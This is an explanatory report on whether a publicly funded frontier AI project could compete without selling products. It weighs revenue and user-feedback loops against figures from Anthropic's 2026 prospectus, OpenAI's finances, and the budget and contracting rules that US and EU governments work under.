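# Can a public AI project keep up without selling products? Revenue, user feedback and government-run AI services

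## What would an AI project lose by not selling products?

A public AI project is an effort to develop artificial intelligence that one or more governments own or direct. Proposals for such projects usually aim at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, most of which private companies now build. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, sell monthly subscriptions to individuals. Many businesses connect their own software to the companies' models through an application programming interface (API) and pay for each request according to the amount of text processed. A public project might earn little or nothing from such sales. Its founders might forbid them to avoid commercial pressure or to keep the models secret, or they might allow them and find that few people buy.

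In its strongest form, the objection to an AI project that sells no products is that it would fall further behind its competitors the longer it stayed out of the market, even if it started level with them. A developer without customers has less money for chips. It knows less about where its models fail, because nobody outside the project relies on them for real work, and its engineers never learn to run a service that millions of people depend on. A government could tolerate these losses if they stayed the same size, but they would grow, because a competitor with customers spends its income on a better model, which draws more customers the next year.

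Two loops carry the argument:

```
Revenue loop:   sales and investment → more compute → better models → more sales
Feedback loop:  people's use → what to fix or reward → better models → more use
```

"Compute" here means processing capacity. Both loops pass through "better models", so a gain in one also speeds up the other.

OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) lists revenue, real-world feedback and a clearer view of demand among the benefits of growing adoption. The company's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, made the same case in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026), where she wrote that better products generate demand, usage and learning, which then help to improve the whole system. An earlier post of hers, quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI CFO defends spending*, included the line "Revenue funds the next leap". Neowin took that post as an attempt to reassure investors,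 which is a good reason to discount it somewhat, since a company that needs enormous amounts of capital will naturally describe its business as self-sustaining. The posts are decent evidence of how OpenAI's managers think, but they don't establish how much revenue or user feedback improves its products, and are only weak evidence on that question.

The loop matters because growth rates matter more here than starting positions. In an invented example, a company and a public project begin with equal compute. Sales let the company triple its compute each year, while the project's budget lets it double. After three years the company has 27 times its starting compute and the project has 8 times, so the project has about 30% as much compute as the company. After *t* years, the project's compute as a fraction of the company's is (*p*/*c*)^*t*, where *p* and *c* are the yearly growth factors of the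 project and the company. If the company's growth slows to match the project's, this fraction stops falling, and customers no longer increase the company's relative lead in compute.

### Training, serving and the chips that do both

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, an untrained model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it makes a poor assistant.

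Post-training makes a pretrained model usable. Developers show the model examples of good answers, have people or other models score its attempts, or set it tasks with checkable results, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. Training then reinforces the behavior that earned high scores. A score used this way is called a reward signal. The feedback loop helps mostly at this stage, because developers can use records of real use to decide which tasks to set and which answers deserve a high score.

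Serving, which engineers also call inference, means running the finished model to answer requests. The weights no longer change, but each fragment of an answer requires new computation, so the bill rises with the number of users and the length of the answers. Running another copy of ordinary software, by contrast, costs next to nothing. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that a frontier model is of no practical use without compute and energy. A government that only published its model's weights for free would therefore not have given its citizens a working assistant.

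Training and serving both consist mostly of multiplying very large tables of numbers, and the same chips can do both. This is why Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) can define compute as the chips, data centres and power that both train models and run them for customers. A developer can move many of its chips between the two jobs as its needs change, although the hardware needs don't overlap completely. A big training run needs a great many chips with fast links between them, whereas serving can be spread over smaller sites, and OpenAI has turned to the chip company Cerebras for especially fast answers from its coding models.

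Customers make it easier to justify buying a large stock of chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that building a computing cluster costs roughly ten times as much as one frontier training run on it. His dollar amounts are out of date, but one would expect such a gap because a run occupies the machines for months and they last for years. A company can use the remaining time to serve paying customers, while a project without customers has to justify the whole purchase by its research. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) explains that Anthropic must book much of its capacity years ahead, before it knows how much its customers will use. If it books more than they need, it can give the surplus to its researchers.

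But customers also use up chips, which people who raise this objection tend to leave out. Friar said in an interview in PBS's *OpenAI focuses on business users amid competition with rival Anthropic* that about 95% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users pay nothing, and all of them draw on the company's computing resources. A project that served nobody could put every chip into research. An opinion column, Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), cites an estimate that frontier developers spend less than 40% of their compute on serving. On that figure, such a project could match a rival's research with a little over 60% of the rival's compute. The column does not name the source of the estimate, so the number deserves little weight, but a project without users must save some compute.

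Revenue and user feedback don't always come together. The free users who make up that 95% supply plenty of feedback but little money, though OpenAI earns something from them through advertising and commerce. A large business contract can bring in plenty of money but little feedback if its terms keep the customer's data out of training.

### Three precedents and four kinds of project

People who design public AI projects usually start from one of three precedents. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, pools money from many states because accelerators became too expensive for universities and then for small countries. It produces research and does not sell to the public.

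The Manhattan Project secretly built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War, with priority access to scarce materials. According to Belfield, much of its money passed through a trust account that officials hid from Congress and the Cabinet.

The United States and a group of allies founded Intelsat in 1964. It owned and ran a shared network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how its members put in capital, paid for the service they used and received a return on their investment.

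Forethought, a research organisation, offers Intelsat as a complement to the CERN and Manhattan Project models because it thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) will probably have mainly commercial uses. It defines AGI as AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work. If Forethought is right, a project based on either of the other two models would stay out of the technology's main use.

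These precedents differ in whether they sell, to whom, and who does the selling. People arguing about public AI often fail to distinguish between four kinds of project that would lose quite different things by not selling products.

| Kind of project | Money | Information from use | Practice in running a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| May not sell | Loses sales and the investment they attract | Loses it unless the project may offer free access | Loses it unless the project may offer free access |
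| May sell, but sells badly | Earns little and still pays for serving | Gets some, from few users | Gets some |
| Sells through companies | Keeps whatever share the contract gives it | Depends on the contract | Stays mostly with the companies |
| Serves only governments and scientists | Earns little beyond other public budgets | Gets expert but narrow feedback | Gets some, on a small scale |

A public AI project could collect feedback from users without selling anything, by offering its service for free. OpenAI first released ChatGPT as a research preview (Friar, 2026, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*) to see what people would do with it, and a public project could do the same. It would then have to pay for the serving out of its own budget, and a popular free service is expensive to run. Only a project that may neither sell nor let outsiders in, such as a secret military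 one, would lose both the revenue and the user feedback.

A project that sells badly may end up worse off than one that never tries, since it has to keep chips and staff ready for customers who do not come. Lockwood (2024) gives a reason to expect this in *A critique of the call for public AI*. The proposal it criticizes counted on affordable, mission-driven staff, and Lockwood replies that nobody in the leading AI companies is affordable by a taxpayer's standards. This is a blog post that argues from experience, without data, but hiring figures point the same way. MIT Sloan reports that roughly 70% of people with a doctorate in AI take jobs in private industry, up from 20% two decades earlier. However, a shortage of good researchers would hurt a project that sold nothing just as badly, so Lockwood's argument counts against public AI projects in general, and only part of it concerns selling.

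Belfield thinks selling through companies is the most realistic arrangement. He proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI firms in which the firms may profit from what they build, because he doubts that they would take part willingly on other terms. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note, proposes that an international body hire one or more companies to do the development, with investors buying shares in stages and outside countries buying access. Under its draft treaty, a two-thirds vote would decide whether a company gets the right to commercialise the results, so the project could keep or give up most of its income depending on a decision made after its founding. The contract also needs a separate clause on user feedback, because the company that deals with customers sees the failures first,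 and a government that negotiated only a share of the profits could learn almost nothing from users.

Funding is difficult for a project that serves only governments and scientists. A ministry that pays for access gives the project an income, perhaps a steadier one than a yearly grant, but the payment only moves public money from one budget to another and attracts no private investors. The users would be demanding, and many of them could explain exactly why an answer was wrong. However, there would be far fewer of them than ChatGPT has, and they would bring a narrower range of problems.

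### What the claim needs in order to hold

The case for selling products depends on sales paying for a large part of development, and Anthropic's finances give it strong initial support. The company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, almost twice what it spent on compute and infrastructure, according to figures Hindustan Times took from its share prospectus.

A developer also has to learn something from use that it cannot learn another way. MIT Sloan cites the large data sets that businesses accumulate by operating as a reason industry dominates AI research. Friar's account of ChatGPT fits with this, since she says nobody had predicted how many people would take it up. But much of what she describes is knowledge about demand. OpenAI learned that parents use a chatbot to plan trips and manage household budgets, which helps it decide what to sell. That knowledge may not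 make the next model better at physics or programming, so a public project that cares mainly about capability could do without much of it.

Finally, the claim requires that neither loop have an adequate substitute. Taxes and government borrowing could replace revenue, and a project's own staff, public agencies and scientists could replace customers. AI systems that improve AI are another possible substitute for customer feedback. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as putting such systems at the core of its business plan, even though it has a great many customers. If that plan works, progress will depend less on what customers report and probably more on compute, because automated researchers need chips to run on. That would weaken the feedback half of the claim and strengthen the revenue half, which would be bad for a public project with eager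 users and a small budget.

All of this assumes that rivals keep selling products. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* considers the possibility that leading companies will keep their best models for their own products, which would probably cost them API revenue. They would still have customers, so the comparison with a public project would still hold. Under Forethought's 2026 proposal, however, member countries would agree to stop training frontier models outside the project, and countries that refused would lose AI-related trade. With that monopoly, the project could forgo sales and feedback without any company in a member country overtaking it. It might advance more slowly than the companies would have, but Forethought wants the monopoly partly so that the project can slow down.

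## How much of frontier AI development do product sales pay for?

Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders could only guess how much of frontier AI development product sales paid for. In January, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) called AI developers a particularly opaque part of the industry in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, because Google and Meta do not disclose what their AI research units earn, and OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies without public accounts. On 26 October, Anthropic disclosed its accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company must publish before it sells shares to the American public. The figures below come from journalists and financial writers who read the prospectus and the amended version of 2 November, which added third-quarter figures. The 2026 accounts are unaudited.

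Financial Express (2026) reports revenue and operating losses from the filing. An operating loss is the amount by which running costs, such as wages and computing, exceed revenue. Adding the operating loss to revenue therefore gives the company's running costs, and dividing revenue by those costs gives the share that customers paid for.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Share of operating costs covered by revenue |
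|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $551 million | 7% |
| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion | 11% |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | 36% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $693 million | 96% |

From 2023 to 2025, Anthropic's operating costs came to about $16.6 billion. Customers paid $5 billion of that and investors paid nearly all the rest. Even excluding a $1.5 billion legal settlement, revenue covered only about 41% of 2025 costs.

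In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's sales covered its operating costs for the first time, giving it an operating profit (Understanding AI, 2026). Over the first half of the year, its operations brought in more cash than they used. Its prospectus still shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for those six months, but most of that is a non-cash accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares, and the notes became more valuable as the company did.

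### What the investors were buying

By the end of June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to the passages that Zvi quotes from the prospectus. It had therefore used up only about $9.4 billion of its investors' money. A single round in late May had brought in $65 billion of the total (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). The $141.1 billion is therefore a poor measure of what it cost to build the models. It works more like a deposit that makes suppliers willing to sign very large contracts with a young company.

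Such a deposit matters because Anthropic books its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, Anthropic must therefore have ordered much of the capacity it used in early 2026. Its revenue for all of 2024 was $386 million, while its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, about 23 times as much. No supplier could have accepted those orders on the strength of Anthropic's existing customers, so suppliers were relying on money from investors, who were counting on future customers.

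Revenue was still important in those years as evidence for investors, who watched the run rate, a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. InterCapital's investor research paper *Meet the Father of Claude* puts Anthropic's run rate at roughly $87 million in January 2024, $1 billion at the end of that year, $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May 2026, around the time of the $65 billion round. The early revenue was far too small to pay for a frontier model, but it showed that people would buy one and that sales were growing very quickly.

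Investors also offer less when the evidence about a company's prospects gets worse. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October, and at $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances later that month. Slower growth in the third quarter is the likely reason. Their estimates dropped again in November, but technology shares generally had just fallen sharply, so the second drop is weaker evidence about Anthropic.

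Anthropic's listing on 19 November raised $93.5 billion before fees, of which about $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold, according to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026). A private sale of shares brought in another $26 billion. Together, the two sales raised more than three times what customers had paid Anthropic in the first nine months of the year. Investors have supplied roughly $259 billion since the company's founding, while revenue from 2023 to September 2026 was about $38 billion. Customers now pay for nearly everything Anthropic spends, but most of the money it has left to spend came from investors.

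The buyers in the private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC, as Khaleej Times reported in *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). All of them supply chips, memory or computing capacity, so some of their money should return to them as orders. Amazon made a similar arrangement in April, when it promised another $25 billion of investment alongside a compute contract. Sceptics call this circular financing and worry that it makes demand look stronger than it is. These suppliers are helping to finance a customer whose growth they can share in. They would also sell chips to a government for cash, but a public project would have no shares for them to buy.

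### Where the compute goes

Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool and does not publish how it decides the split between training, research and serving. It reports the total bill and the cost of serving paying customers, and Tom's Hardware estimated the other two lines in this table.

| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
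| Free access to Claude (estimate, at most) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use (estimate, at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

About two-thirds of the compute in 2026 went into making better models, if that includes the staff's own use of Claude. The Townhall column's unsourced estimate that developers spent less than 40% of their compute on serving therefore looks about right for at least one company.

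By these figures, a project with the same chips and no users could move the $3 billion of compute spent on customers and free users into research. This would raise its research compute from $5.93 billion to $8.95 billion, about 1.5 times as much. But the project would give up $16.29 billion of revenue, about 1.8 times the entire compute bill.

That comparison is a little unfair to the project without users, because selling also costs money. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and these partners take a cut. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, or roughly $10.7 billion over the half-year. To match the rest of Anthropic's spending in those six months, a public project without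 customers would have needed about $10.7 billion more outside money than Anthropic did.

A year earlier, in the first half of 2025, serving models used 88 cents of every dollar of revenue. After partner fees and marketing, Anthropic kept only 2 cents, or around $23 million on revenue of $1.16 billion. Customers and free users were taking up almost half the compute. If Anthropic had dropped them all, it could have nearly doubled its research compute and lost almost no net income that half-year, but it would also have lost its case to investors. For most of Anthropic's history, its products paid for development indirectly, by attracting capital, and they have paid for it directly only since about the start of 2026.

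The 2026 margin should be treated with caution because it reflects a shortage of compute as well as better technology. Anthropic says its customers have consistently wanted more compute than it has available, and a company that can't serve everyone has little reason to lower its prices. Once enough data centres open, serving customers will probably take a larger share of the compute, and each unit of it may earn less.

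### How long a model keeps earning

The newsletter OnlyCFO noted that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, model versions released in the six months to 30 September 2026 accounted for over 80% of third-quarter revenue. Ordinary software companies sell the same program for years, but Anthropic relied on new models for most of its revenue, so treating its research as an optional extra on top of a profitable service is misleading. When OnlyCFO counted half of research and development spending as a cost of sales, a fraction it admits is arbitrary, the share of revenue left after cost of sales fell from about 85% to 55.5%.

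The 80% figure doesn't show that 80% of the revenue would disappear within six months if the research stopped. Customers move to a new Claude because it is better or cheaper. Anthropic says Opus 5.5, released in September, cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Without Opus 5.5, many of those customers would have kept paying for Opus 5, at least until a competitor offered something better.

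The third quarter was a mild test of this. Zvi thinks Anthropic had a rough patch, in which people disliked several Claude models and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's revenue still rose 47% on the previous quarter. A few months of relatively weak models seem to have slowed the revenue loop without reversing it. A full stop would be much worse, since the gap to competitors would widen every month, but income would still be more likely to decline over several quarters than to vanish in one.

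A government that hopes to acquire one good model and live on the sales would therefore have to keep paying for research to have anything to sell the following year. But if customers move to the best recent model this readily, a latecomer also has a better chance, because a large existing customer base gives its competitors limited protection. OpenAI, for example, lost its revenue lead over Anthropic in 2026. It took in $5.7 billion in the first quarter to Anthropic's $4.7 billion, but in the second quarter Anthropic took in $11.6 billion to OpenAI's $6.7 billion, based on the OpenAI figures in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026).

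### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI still depends on investors for about half of what it spends. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) summarises press accounts of an investor presentation, according to which third-quarter revenue rose by around 50% to $10 billion and the operating loss was $10.9 billion. Revenue therefore covered about 48% of operating costs. The Financial Times reported a larger quarterly loss of $13.5 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026), which would reduce the share to about 43%.

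The full-year picture is similar. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI will use up $45 billion more cash than it takes in this year and another $40 billion in 2027, when it expects revenue to triple to $105 billion. That implies revenue of about $35 billion in 2026, so the company would spend about $2.30 for every dollar it gets from customers. These figures are leaked projections. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) puts the 2026 cash burn roughly 80% above an earlier figure, so the forecast for 2027 deserves some suspicion.

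Free users account for part of the gap between the two companies, since only about 100 million of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 8.5%, pay. The revenue gap is also somewhat smaller than it looks. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales, according to the Russian-language article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).

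Investors have kept paying regardless. OpenAI reportedly raised another $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Vinod Khosla, one of its earliest backers, defends the strategy by arguing that heavy investment in compute and the company's own chips will make it cheaper to run than its competitors, and that the volume of text its models process matters more than this year's revenue. He has a large stake in being right, but his argument fairly describes how the revenue loop works before sales pay for development. Investors will pay for the compute for years if they believe the sales will follow.

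Google and Meta can pay for their models with revenue from advertising and other established businesses. Neither publishes separate accounts for its AI research, so outsiders can't calculate what share of the cost its AI products cover. Google develops its own frontier models, but it also receives some of the money people pay for Claude, a competing product. It owns part of Anthropic, resells Claude through its cloud service, and has a contract under which Anthropic will pay it about $121.3 billion for computing capacity (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

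A public project would resemble Google's and Meta's AI units more than Anthropic, because it would rely on income it did not earn. Google and Meta are decent evidence that a developer can work at a very large scale this way. But their managers expect AI to protect or enlarge the businesses that pay for it, and a finance ministry has no equally direct reason to keep raising the budget.

### Commitments, slower growth and falling prices

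Anthropic's present profits may not be enough to pay for what it has promised to buy. As of its November filing, its purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $447.5 billion of that falls due before December 2030, or somewhat over $100 billion a year, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Anthropic's revenue run rate in November was $81 billion (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*), which would not cover the average annual payment even if all of it went to compute.

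Most of these contracts are hard to leave. Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036 whether or not it uses the capacity, and its agreement with Google also sets a minimum. But either side can end Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Tully counted seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that about 70% of that value could not be cancelled.

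One alternative to long-term contracts is to rent compute at short notice. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter and paid well above the prices in its multi-year contracts. This was the main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. A buyer that can promise only a year's budget at a time would probably pay more for each chip than one that can commit for ten years, but it would have less risk of being left with chips it doesn't need.

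The risk is real because Anthropic's growth has slowed. Revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Compute spending rose faster than revenue, from about $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion, so revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to about $1.70. Understanding AI considers the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is close to saturation, in which case the company could struggle to pay for what it has ordered. But one slower quarter is weak evidence of saturation. Growth of 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year, and the November run rate is well above the third quarter's pace of about $68 billion a year.

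Falling prices may be the more serious threat to the revenue loop. Price cuts and negotiated discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. OpenAI has lowered the prices of its cheaper models and told investors it might cut further. Open models, whose weights are published for anyone to run, add to the pressure because a cloud company that hosts one has to recover only the cost of serving it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents of each dollar of sales on serving, leaving 85 cents for research and everything else. If it had charged half as much for the same usage, its revenue would have been $8.1 billion, less than its compute bill. Lower prices would have attracted more usage, but Anthropic did not have the chips to serve it.

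Some of Anthropic's sales may be helping the competitors that push prices down. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. The newsletter OnlyCFO takes these to be mainly other developers distilling Claude, or training their own models on its answers, but gives no evidence for this. If it is right, Anthropic earned around $2 billion in nine months from companies that were copying its product. A project that kept its models to itself would forgo this income too, but its models would be much harder to copy.

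## Could public budgets keep pace with growing product revenue?

The United States government borrowed about $1.8 trillion in its 2025 fiscal year, roughly 22 times Anthropic's annual revenue run rate in November 2026. Any large, rich country could pay for a frontier AI project if its legislature wanted one. It is much less certain that the legislature would raise the budget fast enough to keep pace with a company whose revenue can more than double in a quarter, or that it would still be funding the project five years later.

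### From request to contract in Washington

US federal agencies begin drafting their budget requests about 18 months before the fiscal year opens on 1 October, and the president sends Congress a combined budget in the winter or spring. Congress then passes two kinds of law. An authorisation act sets up a programme and its rules, and often names a maximum sum, but it supplies no money. An appropriation act gives an agency the legal power to commit a stated amount for a stated purpose, often within a single year. Once the president has signed it, the agency can place orders, and the Treasury pays the bills as they fall due.

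Congress often finishes its annual spending bills late. In the meantime it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds agencies at about the previous year's rate and generally stops them from starting anything new. Most programmes can manage on that for a few months, but one that needs twice as much money as last year gets only about half of what it planned for. If Congress fails to pass even a stopgap, agencies generally have to stop operating, as the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, explains in its account of the October 2025 funding lapse. That shutdown lasted 43 days.

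The Genesis Mission, a programme led by the Department of Energy to speed up science with AI, still had no 2027 appropriation in late November 2026, almost two months into the fiscal year. The department was working at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap due to expire on 11 December. The White House had asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 fiscal year, but FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate committee's draft recommends up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices.

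A late budget mainly causes delay. The Antideficiency Act, which dates from 1870, generally bars officials from committing the government to payments before Congress has appropriated the money, or beyond the amount appropriated. According to Mondaq's *Evolution of the multiyear rule*, an agency therefore needs specific permission in law to sign a contract for several years. Under the related bona fide needs rule, one year's money may pay only for that year's needs. *Multiyear Contracting and the Bona Fide Needs Rule*, a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, describes a breach in which the National Cancer Institute used 2008 money to add services to a contract, but the services began in the 2009 fiscal year.

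An agency would find it very hard to sign a contract like Anthropic's ten-year deal with Amazon under these rules. As GAO notes, Congress has made an exception that lets agencies use one year's appropriation for service contracts of up to five years. But the agency must set aside either the full price or the first year's cost plus the estimated cost of cancelling. If it has to pay for the chips even when it cancels, cancelling costs nearly as much as continuing, so the exception doesn't help much.

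An agency could instead buy the chips outright, but it would need the full price up front. Or it could sign for one year with options to renew. The supplier would then carry the risk that Congress won't renew, and the supplier would probably charge for that risk. Electricity is easier because a separate statute permits utility contracts of up to ten years. A project could therefore have a ten-year contract for power but only a five-year contract for chips.

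### Longer budgets in Europe

The European Union plans its spending seven years at a time. The framework for 2021 to 2027 allows about €1.2 trillion and sets a ceiling for each broad area of spending. Each annual budget then sets one limit on the contracts the EU may sign that year (commitments) and another on the payments it may make. The European Commission can therefore sign a contract now and pay for it over several years, which is roughly what a buyer of compute needs.

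The drawback is that the framework is hard to change. Every member government must agree to a new one, the European Parliament must consent, and negotiations take about two years. A project that nobody foresaw when governments settled the current framework in 2020 must draw on another programme or a fairly small reserve, or wait until 2028.

CERN's member states pay yearly contributions in proportion to their national incomes. CERN's budget is around 1.4 billion Swiss francs a year, roughly what Anthropic spent on compute in an average month of early 2026. The funding is mostly steady, but in 1996, while CERN was preparing to build the Large Hadron Collider, Germany pressed for lower contributions and the members agreed to cut them. CERN later borrowed €300 million from the European Investment Bank to help finish the collider, which started up in 2008, nearly 14 years after the members approved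 it.

### Ways round the yearly vote

Congress can loosen its own rules. An advance appropriation grants money now for use in a later year, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 used this method to fund five years of semiconductor subsidies. A no-year appropriation never expires, so an agency can save it for a large purchase. GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2016) also covers contract authority, borrowing authority and offsetting collections, which are receipts that an agency may spend. Contract authority would let an agency sign a chip contract early, but the agency would still need a further law before it could pay, according to training slides from AGA, an association of government accountants.

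For a project that sells products, the most important budget device is a revolving fund, which lets an agency keep and spend what it earns. Without one, the Miscellaneous Receipts Act requires agencies to turn over the money they receive to the Treasury. *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* describes the Act's purpose as keeping agencies dependent on Congress. A public AI service could sign up 100 million subscribers and still have no extra money for chips the following year. The service could reinvest its revenue only if its founding statute exempted it from the Act.

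The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) has such freedom. Congress created this federal corporation in 1933 to control floods and generate electricity in a poor part of the South, and paid for much of its early construction through appropriations. In the mid-1950s federal agencies, mainly the one that enriched uranium for weapons, used about half of its power. In 1959 Congress allowed the TVA to sell bonds and required its electricity business to cover its own costs, and that business has received no appropriations since. It now sells more than $12 billion of electricity a year and serves about ten million people.

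A public body can eventually fund itself from sales, and government customers can help it do so. But this took the TVA 26 years, and it would be harder for an AI project. A dam from the 1930s still produces the same electricity as a new one, whereas Anthropic depends on continually releasing new models for most of its revenue.

The TVA also survived overestimating demand at great expense. It planned 17 nuclear reactors and finished fewer than half of them, and by the mid-1990s its debt was close to the $30 billion limit Congress set in 1979. Households in the region paid higher bills because most had no other supplier. An AI project that ordered too many chips would find it harder to recover the cost from its users, because they could quickly switch to a competitor such as Claude.

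### Apollo, the Super Collider and the Manhattan Project

Apollo is the usual example of what a determined government can do. NASA's spending rose eightfold in five years, from $0.7 billion in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, and its share of the federal budget grew from under 1% to about 4.4%. Spending grew by about 50% a year on average and doubled within a single year only once. A company that doubled its compute every year would have 32 times as much after five years.

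NASA's budget also started to fall three years before the first Moon landing. By 1975 NASA was spending about $3.3 billion, around 1% of the federal budget, and it had cancelled the last three planned landings. Congress funded NASA generously to race the Soviet Union and lost interest once America was winning. A frontier AI project would need its largest budgets in its later years, after the novelty had worn off, and it has no obvious milestone like the Moon landing after which it could safely stop.

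Congress treated the Superconducting Super Collider more harshly. This particle accelerator was planned for an 87-kilometre ring under Texas, and in 1987 officials put its cost at $4.4 billion. By 1993 estimates had passed $11 billion and most of the hoped-for foreign contributions had not arrived. Congress cancelled it that October, after the project had spent about $2 billion and dug some 23 kilometres of tunnel. The overrun gave legislators a defensible reason to cancel, so they weren't simply being fickle. But an AI project would probably also exceed its first estimate, since its costs depend on how fast its competitors move, and Congress would have a similar reason to cancel it at every yearly vote.

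The Manhattan Project cost about $1.9 billion through 1945, nearly all of it spent within about three years, and took roughly 1% of federal spending at its peak. This is the best evidence that a state can move as quickly as a well-funded company. But the project was funded during a world war, and only a few congressional leaders knew what the money was for. An open project in peacetime would have to defend its budget in public, and an international one would have to do so in several parliaments.

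### What governments are paying for AI

Governments have put much less into AI so far. For the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy announced $320 million of investments in December 2025 and a $293 million call for research teams the following March. In October 2026 it announced $159 million of second-phase awards and $96 million for early-career researchers (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). The Senate draft's $467.8 million would have paid Anthropic's compute bill for nine or ten days in the first half of the year. Genesis mostly applies AI to scientific problems and doesn't try to match Claude. A public frontier project would be asking the same committees for far more money.

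MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission* gives a larger total of more than $5 billion, promised by more than 15 agencies. The agencies are contributing data, computers and facilities as well as research funding, so a good part of that total is probably not new cash for AI. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, which also includes non-cash contributions.

Some of the money may come at the expense of other science. The same 2027 budget request would cut the National Science Foundation's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion (Liu, 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). Darío Gil, who runs Genesis, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to the project (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The department's chief of staff, Carl Coe, seemed more worried about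 later budgets. "The out years is what we really need to solidify," he told an audience in April (FedScoop, *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*).

Europe has announced more money but firmly committed little of it. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", large data centres where companies, researchers and public bodies could train and run models. The plan combines up to €10 billion of EU and national money with at least €20 billion that the Commission hopes to attract from investors. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) puts the committed amount at only about €1 billion. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* gives a matching maximum for the EU's share of the first phase, with up to €100 million for each of four projects and up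 to €200 million for each of three larger ones. A second phase could add up to €4 billion of EU money.

The timetable is also slow by the industry's standards. Bidding closed on 12 November, and the Commission expects to choose the winners by early 2027. The sites must open within 18 months of signing their contracts, so some may not be running until late 2028. The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* compares the package with the more than $600 billion that large American technology companies planned to spend on data centres in 2026 alone.

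### A European budget against one company's research compute

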